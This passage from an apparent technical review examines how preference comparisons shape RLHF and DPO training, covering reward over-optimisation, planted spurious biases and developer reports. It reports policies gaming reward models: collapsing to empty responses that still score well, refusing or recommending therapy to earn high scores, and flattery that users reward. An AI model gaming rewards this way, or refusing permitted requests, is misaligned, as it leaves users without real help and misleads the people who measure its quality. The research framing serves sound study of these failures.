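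Label noise explains part of this. At the start of DPO, every label pushes on the policy with the same basic strength. If a judge prefers the better answer 55% of the time, 55 of every 100 labels push toward that answer and 45 push away from it, for a net push of 10. At 95%, the net push is 90. This is compatible with the statistical result that comparisons with even odds are the most informative, because that result concerns how precisely labels measure the size of a gap, whereas DPO depends mainly on the direction of the push.

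The most uncertain pairs had almost no value for DPO, although they trained a slightly better reward model than random pairs (by 0.019, just within the noise). Neither paper found that uncertainty-based selection beat random selection for DPO.

The pairs in the last row, each from one large and one small model, produced the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. They need no judge, because the method assumes that the large model's answer is better. A reward model can therefore predict every label by recognising the large model's style, which is of little use when both answers come from the same policy. Wide quality gaps don't seem to be the problem, because DeltaUCB also selects for them and trained the best reward model in the table. Its pairs come from many models, so style alone doesn't identify the better answer. Nobody in this comparison trained a policy on these reward models.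 In PPO, a reward model would have to rank responses from a single policy, which resemble one another far more than the answers of 30 models do.

### Over-optimisation and the number of comparisons

The general name for a rising reward-model score combined with flat or falling true quality, as in the Atari runs with frozen reward models, is reward over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by letting a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It labelled the comparisons, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and the gold model then scored the policies that trained against the smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

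gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. (This β is not the penalty weight in PPO and DPO.)

With made-up values of 0.6 for α and 0.2 for β, the gold score peaks at 1.48 when d is 7.4 and then declines. With a worse reward model, for which β is 0.3, it peaks at only 0.82, when d is 2.7. If a designer using the worse model continued until d reached 7.4, the gold score would fall back to about zero, while the reward model's own score might still be rising.

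More comparisons raised the peak in the gold model's score and made the later decline smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance, and training against them produced little improvement. Above that number, more data helped reward models of every size. Because the gold model is itself a network, these curves show how one reward model differs from another, and a reward model may differ from people's judgements in other ways.

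A more recent example shows how bad the decline can be. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B with DPO on labels from Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety, they checked 16 responses at intervals:

| Training step | Average length in characters | Empty responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | 0 of 16 |
| 100 | 97 | 1 of 16 |
| 200 | 59 | 10 of 16 |
| 300 | 4 | 15 of 16 |
| 500 and later | 0 | 16 of 16 |

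By the end, the policy gave only empty responses, yet its win rate was above 70%. An empty response can't be unsafe, which may be why the reward model scored it so well. Fresh on-policy labels throughout training did not prevent this failure. Unlike in the Atari runs, the faulty reward model supplied the labels, and each new batch reinforced the bias towards shorter responses. Oh and colleagues detected the collapse only because they also read the responses and ran standard benchmarks.

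The number of comparisons is one of several factors that affect the trained policy. Ivison, Wang and colleagues varied the main ones separately in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). Better preference data brought the largest improvements, up to 8% in instruction following and truthfulness. Using PPO instead of DPO added up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general tasks. A larger reward model improved results by up to 5% in mathematics but surprisingly little elsewhere.

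The later results mostly support this order. Melikidze and colleagues kept the prompts, starting model and optimiser the same and varied only the choice of pairs, which moved the average DPO gain from 0.016 to 0.137. They repeated the comparison on three more prompt collections, the largest with 272,000 prompts, and the rules that select pairs with wide gaps remained among the best. But reward models trained on Skywork, a hand-curated dataset, were better than those trained on new pairs built from its prompts. The best dataset for DPO can differ from the best one for a reward model, so rankings based on DPO results need checking before anyone uses them to choose data for PPO.

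### When both responses share the flaw

On-policy comparisons can correct a flaw only if some of the policy's responses are free of it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a case where few of the good responses are free of the flaw. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model so that, on certain prompts, its better answers tended to contain the word "AI", which was irrelevant to their quality, and its worse answers didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst formed a comparison pair.

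In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred response contained the word. In 0.12%, or about six pairs, only the rejected response did. The labels were reasonable, and a survey of people produced a similar imbalance (36.1% against 1.3%). But a comparison doesn't record the reason for a choice, so the reward model learned to reward the word as well as the quality of the response. In new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with the word higher 76.9% of the time.

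Hahm and colleagues trained the policy on these pairs once with a reward model and PPO, and once with DPO. In both cases, the share of responses containing the word rose from 19% to 100%, and the win rate against the original model also rose. This is unusually direct evidence that a problem in the comparisons can affect both PPO and DPO.

They then tried the standard remedy of labelling the optimised policy's behaviour. In each new iteration, the best model so far wrote four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. They added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model on the whole collection, and restarted PPO from the original policy. The second and third iterations made no difference to the bias. In the fourth it grew more slowly, and in the fifth it grew much less, but the win rate also improved more slowly in the fifth.

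The Bradley–Terry formula shows why the remedy works so poorly. Suppose the reward model's score is

score = quality + w × k

where k is 1 if the response contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. The optimised policy uses the word in nearly every response, so w × k is the same on both sides and cancels out. As with the pairs in which both robots stayed on their feet, more comparisons of this kind give the reward model no reason to change w.

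The new pairs can dilute the old ones. If all the pairs added over four iterations contained the word on both sides, one-sided pairs that favour the word would fall from 41% to 14% of the collection, which would have grown from 5,120 pairs to 15,360. A network trained on that mixture has more pairs in which only quality can account for the preference, and it may come to rely less on the word. But there would still be about 2,110 pairs in favour of the word and six against. Dilution is also unreliable. In a separate test, Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs of the harmful kind into an ordinary dataset, and 5% was enough to increase the bias when they sampled many responses and kept the highest-scoring one.

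Other reward models didn't solve the problem either. The bias still reached 100% with a method that averages the weights of several reward models, presumably because all of them had learned it from the same pairs. Two other methods held the bias to 59% and 67%, but their win rates reached only 64% and 70%, compared with over 90% for the averaged model.

To lower w, the data would need comparisons between a good answer that contains the word and an equally good one that doesn't. GPT-4.1 could have labelled such pairs correctly, since it preferred the version without the word in 79% of matched cases. But the policy didn't produce these pairs, so they would have to come from another model or from edited responses, much as the reference policy in the reward-repair experiments supplied trajectories that the agent never produced on its own.

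Correcting the reward model may not remove the bias, because the policy's good answers still contain the word. When Hahm and colleagues scored the policy's responses with four independent reward models that showed no preference for the word, choosing the highest-scoring of many samples still made the word more common. In the opposite test, they used the biased comparisons to train policies without the built-in link between the word and quality. PPO then raised the bias from 10% to 21% in one model and from 11% to 15% in another, much smaller increases than in the original policy. They planted the link in the original policy deliberately, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces links as strong.

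## What developers of deployed systems report

Companies that build chatbots collect far more human comparisons than most experimenters can afford, and they collect them on models that people use. Their technical reports are a good guide to which sampling methods are practical at scale and what goes wrong. The reports are weaker evidence about what causes an improvement, because a company usually changes the labels, the prompts, the training settings and sometimes the labellers' instructions between versions. It seldom trains a second model that differs in only one of these, so most of the reported improvements are before-and-after comparisons.

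### InstructGPT: many pairs from one prompt

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI had labellers rank four to nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of four gives 6 pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's dataset could supply between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

Pairs from the same prompt aren't independent. If a labeller overrates one response out of nine, the mistake can affect all eight pairs that contain it. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because that pass trained it on each response several times. OpenAI then put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update, so the network scored each response only once. The loss averages over those pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs counts no more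 than one with six. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved greatly.

If pairs from one prompt end up in both the training data and the test data, the same dependence will make the reward model's measured accuracy too high.

Most of the ranked responses came from supervised policies, which had only learned to imitate demonstrations, with a smaller share from PPO policies. Labellers still preferred the largest finished model to its supervised counterpart 73% of the time. PPO can therefore improve a policy a good deal even when most of the labels rank responses from the supervised policies it starts from. Only a matching run on fresher labels could show how much more they would have added.

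### Anthropic: new models every week

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They suspected that their reward models were unreliable at high scores because the data contained few very good responses. So roughly once a week for about five weeks, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies.

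Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so they often deployed several versions at once. The final reward model, trained on all the data, had these accuracies on held-out comparisons:

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 74% |
| Best of several samples, usually 16, by an early reward model | 52,000 | 70% |
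| Policies from the weekly updates | 22,000 | 67% |

The accuracy falls even though the reward model had trained on all three kinds of data. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so lower accuracy on a newer batch doesn't by itself mean the reward model is out of date.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies trained with the weekly data, but those policies also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test. They trained one policy on the 44,000 comparisons from the starting model and another on a dataset of the same size, with about 15,000 comparisons from each source. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second.

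This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters, and it avoids the unequal label counts in some later DPO experiments. It doesn't isolate the effect of the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from picking the best of several samples, which doesn't require an updated policy. Bai and colleagues also note that their group of crowdworkers changed and that the group's quality probably improved over time, so the later labels may simply have been better.

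When Bai and colleagues collected data on harmful requests, crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful response, which then continued the conversation. So beyond the first turn, the dataset contained hardly any examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. A policy could get a very good score just by refusing, and many early policies recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly fixed this. Bai and colleagues recommend asking crowdworkers to pick the best response instead.

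### Llama: two different models in each pair

*Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which Meta collected in weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between responses from two model variants, sampled at varying temperatures (a setting that controls randomness) to make the pairs more diverse. Before each new round of tuning, Meta collected comparisons on the latest chat models to keep the reward model accurate on their responses. Meta gives this accuracy benefit as a reason for its schedule but does not present it as a measured result.

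The helpfulness reward model was right on 81% of the pairs in which annotators called one response significantly better, but on only 55% of those with a negligible difference. *Llama 2* also claims that, all else being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model. The robot experiments with simulated labellers give reason to doubt this, since large differences between reward models sometimes had almost no effect on the policy.

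Up to the fourth version, Meta trained the policy by sampling many responses and imitating the highest-scoring ones. Learning only from the second version's samples made the third version worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best samples from all earlier versions solved the problem, though Meta gives no figures.

Meta kept this approach for its next models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new comparisons between responses from two different models. Meta trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but used only the latest batches for DPO. This suits DPO, which is more sensitive to old responses. Some rankings also placed an edited response above both sampled ones. Such edits can remove a flaw that all the policy's own answers share.

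### CharacterFlywheel: how quickly a reward model goes out of date

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of repeated labelling in a working product. It describes training the model behind Meta's AI characters, which users chat with for entertainment on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta finished 15 versions between March 2024 and March 2025, the last eight after the public launch.

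After each release, the team selected conversations from the new model's traffic and removed near-duplicates. No single character could supply more than 3% of the sample. For static comparisons, annotators then read a finished conversation and judged alternative final responses. For interactive comparisons, they chatted with the character and judged two responses at every turn. The team filtered out pairs based on differences in length or emoji count, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to rely on them.

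Nie and colleagues trained a new reward model on all the labels each time a batch arrived, and tested every reward model on every batch. The batches date from 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024. Each cell gives the accuracy on static comparisons and then on interactive ones:

| Newest training labels | September test | October test | November test | December test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
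| September | 72.5% / 60.8% | 57.2% / 50.3% | 55.8% / 50.0% | 57.5% / 51.3% |
| October | 71.5% / 63.4% | 72.1% / 64.4% | 55.7% / 51.0% | 55.5% / 52.1% |
| November | 73.2% / 64.5% | 74.3% / 62.4% | 72.5% / 62.8% | 61.9% / 54.6% |
| December | 74.2% / 64.4% | 73.5% / 63.1% | 75.4% / 64.8% | 74.2% / 66.9% |

A reward model got roughly 55% to 60% of static comparisons and 50% to 55% of interactive ones right on batches that arrived after its training. Guessing would get 50% of either kind right. The September model was 72.5% accurate on September's comparisons but 57.2% accurate on comparisons from less than a month later, so a developer who tested it only on September's would have overestimated its accuracy on new data.

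Adding October's batch of the older kind of labels left accuracy on November's static comparisons at about 56%, and only November's own labels raised it to 72.5%. The older labels did no visible harm, because accuracy on the earlier batches held steady as new data came in. The table doesn't show whether the older labels were still useful, since no reward model was trained on the newest batch alone.

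Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. They attribute the especially poor results on interactive comparisons to a larger shift in the data or a more complex task, since live conversations change as they develop. They say old and new labels could be combined because their guidelines were consistent.

Noisier interactive labels can explain part of the pattern. If a share e of the test answers is flipped at random, the measured accuracy becomes

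50% + (1 − 2e) × (accuracy without noise − 50%)

Noise therefore shrinks a reward model's advantage over guessing by the same factor on every equally noisy batch. The September model kept about 30% of its advantage on later static batches, but at most 12% on later interactive ones. Reward models trained on the later interactive labels reached 63% to 67% accuracy, so those labels weren't unusually noisy. Noise explains why accuracy is low on all interactive batches, but not why it falls almost to chance on new ones.

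The annotators or instructions may also have changed. Nie and colleagues describe their guidelines as consistent, but they changed the specific questions during development and adjusted the guidelines after a version that used too many emojis. In OpenAI's tests, however, reward models' accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% on labellers whose answers they hadn't trained on. A routine change of staff would need to have a much larger effect here, though people may disagree more about what is engaging than about what follows an instruction. If the annotators had reversed their standards, the new labels should also have lowered accuracy on the old batches.

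The accuracy doesn't keep falling with time. The September model was no worse on December's static comparisons than on October's, even though the product had gone through several versions. This is hard to explain by gradual changes in the policy alone. Something specific to each batch seems to matter, such as its topics, its annotators or the new image feature.

Overlap between training and test data could produce the same pattern. The paper doesn't explain how the team split each batch. If turns from the same conversation were in both the training and test sets, accuracy on the batches used for training would be too high, and the drop on new batches would look larger than it was. The result is a strong reason to test a reward model on comparisons from the latest policy before training against it, but the 15-point drop may overstate the effect of changes in the policy.

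### What happened to the product

After launch, Meta tested each version against the previous one for a week on randomly chosen groups of users. Breadth measures how many people engage with the characters and on how many days, and depth measures how much those people use them. The last two columns show how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old one's:

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Reward-model win rate, user traffic | Reward-model win rate, internal traffic |
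|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Six of the eight versions improved both measures, although the paper's text gives the number as seven. For four of them (V10, V11, V13 and V14), the 95% confidence intervals exclude zero on both measures. Because Meta assigned users at random, these tests are good evidence that the newer versions increased engagement, but they don't show that fresh labels were responsible. Image generation alone raised breadth by 1.7% in a test on V9, about as much as that version's total gain, and a change of reinforcement-learning algorithm added 1.5% in another test.

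V12 is a case of reward over-optimisation in a live product. It had the highest reward-model win rate on user traffic and the worst result for depth. Its reward model was probably about as accurate as those for the other three releases. Each batch of labels in the accuracy table is dated exactly a week before a release, which suggests that V10 to V13 used the four reward models in that table. Each model was between 72% and 74% accurate on its own static batch, while the releases' changes in depth ranged from −2.9% to +19.4%.

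Nie and colleagues now try to keep the win rate below 65% and say V13 to V15 did. But their table lists a 68.1% win rate on user traffic for V14, which had the largest gain in breadth. A large gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign. The gap was 27 points for V12 and 11 for V14, but one failure isn't enough to set a threshold.

The best evidence for using fresh data comes from a test that changed the prompts rather than the labels. Two policies started reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint, one with conversations from the latest model's traffic and the other with conversations from earlier versions. The policy trained on the latest traffic had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Each prompt contains the model's earlier replies, and a policy tends to copy their style. In another experiment, the average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during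 training, even though the reward model's inputs contained no emojis. Prompts from old conversations can therefore carry an earlier model's style into the new policy, even when the labels are fresh.

People may spend longer with a character that flatters them, so higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean higher quality. Other measures also improved, at least before launch. Annotators preferred V3's responses to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 37.4% of comparisons, and V7's in 46.2%. The share of responses that broke a character's instructions, as judged by another language model, fell from 26.6% in V2 to 5.8% in V8.

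### What companies disclose

Few companies publish this much. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. These documents mostly explain what form the human labels take, but give little detail on how developers choose prompts, filter data or select annotators. Recent documents often omit any description of how developers collected human feedback. The survey includes documents only up to August 2025, so it doesn't cover changes made in 2026.

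Chalkidis also finds that developers increasingly rely on model-generated data. A language model can follow written principles to produce or judge responses, which makes it cheap to label the latest policy's responses as often as needed. Mistral AI limited this stage of training for its reasoning model, Magistral, to problems whose solutions a program can check, and these checks remain valid when the policy changes.

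Conversations with Meta's characters have no correct answer to check, so Nie and colleagues still use annotators' comparisons as their main reward. They tried learning from users' reactions instead, but users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. A reward model trained on those reactions could teach the policy to flatter, so the team uses them only as an extra score when choosing responses for the policy to imitate.

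Even this detailed account leaves out the number of comparisons in each batch, so another developer can't calculate how many new labels it took to bring the reward model's accuracy back up, or what a monthly refresh would cost.
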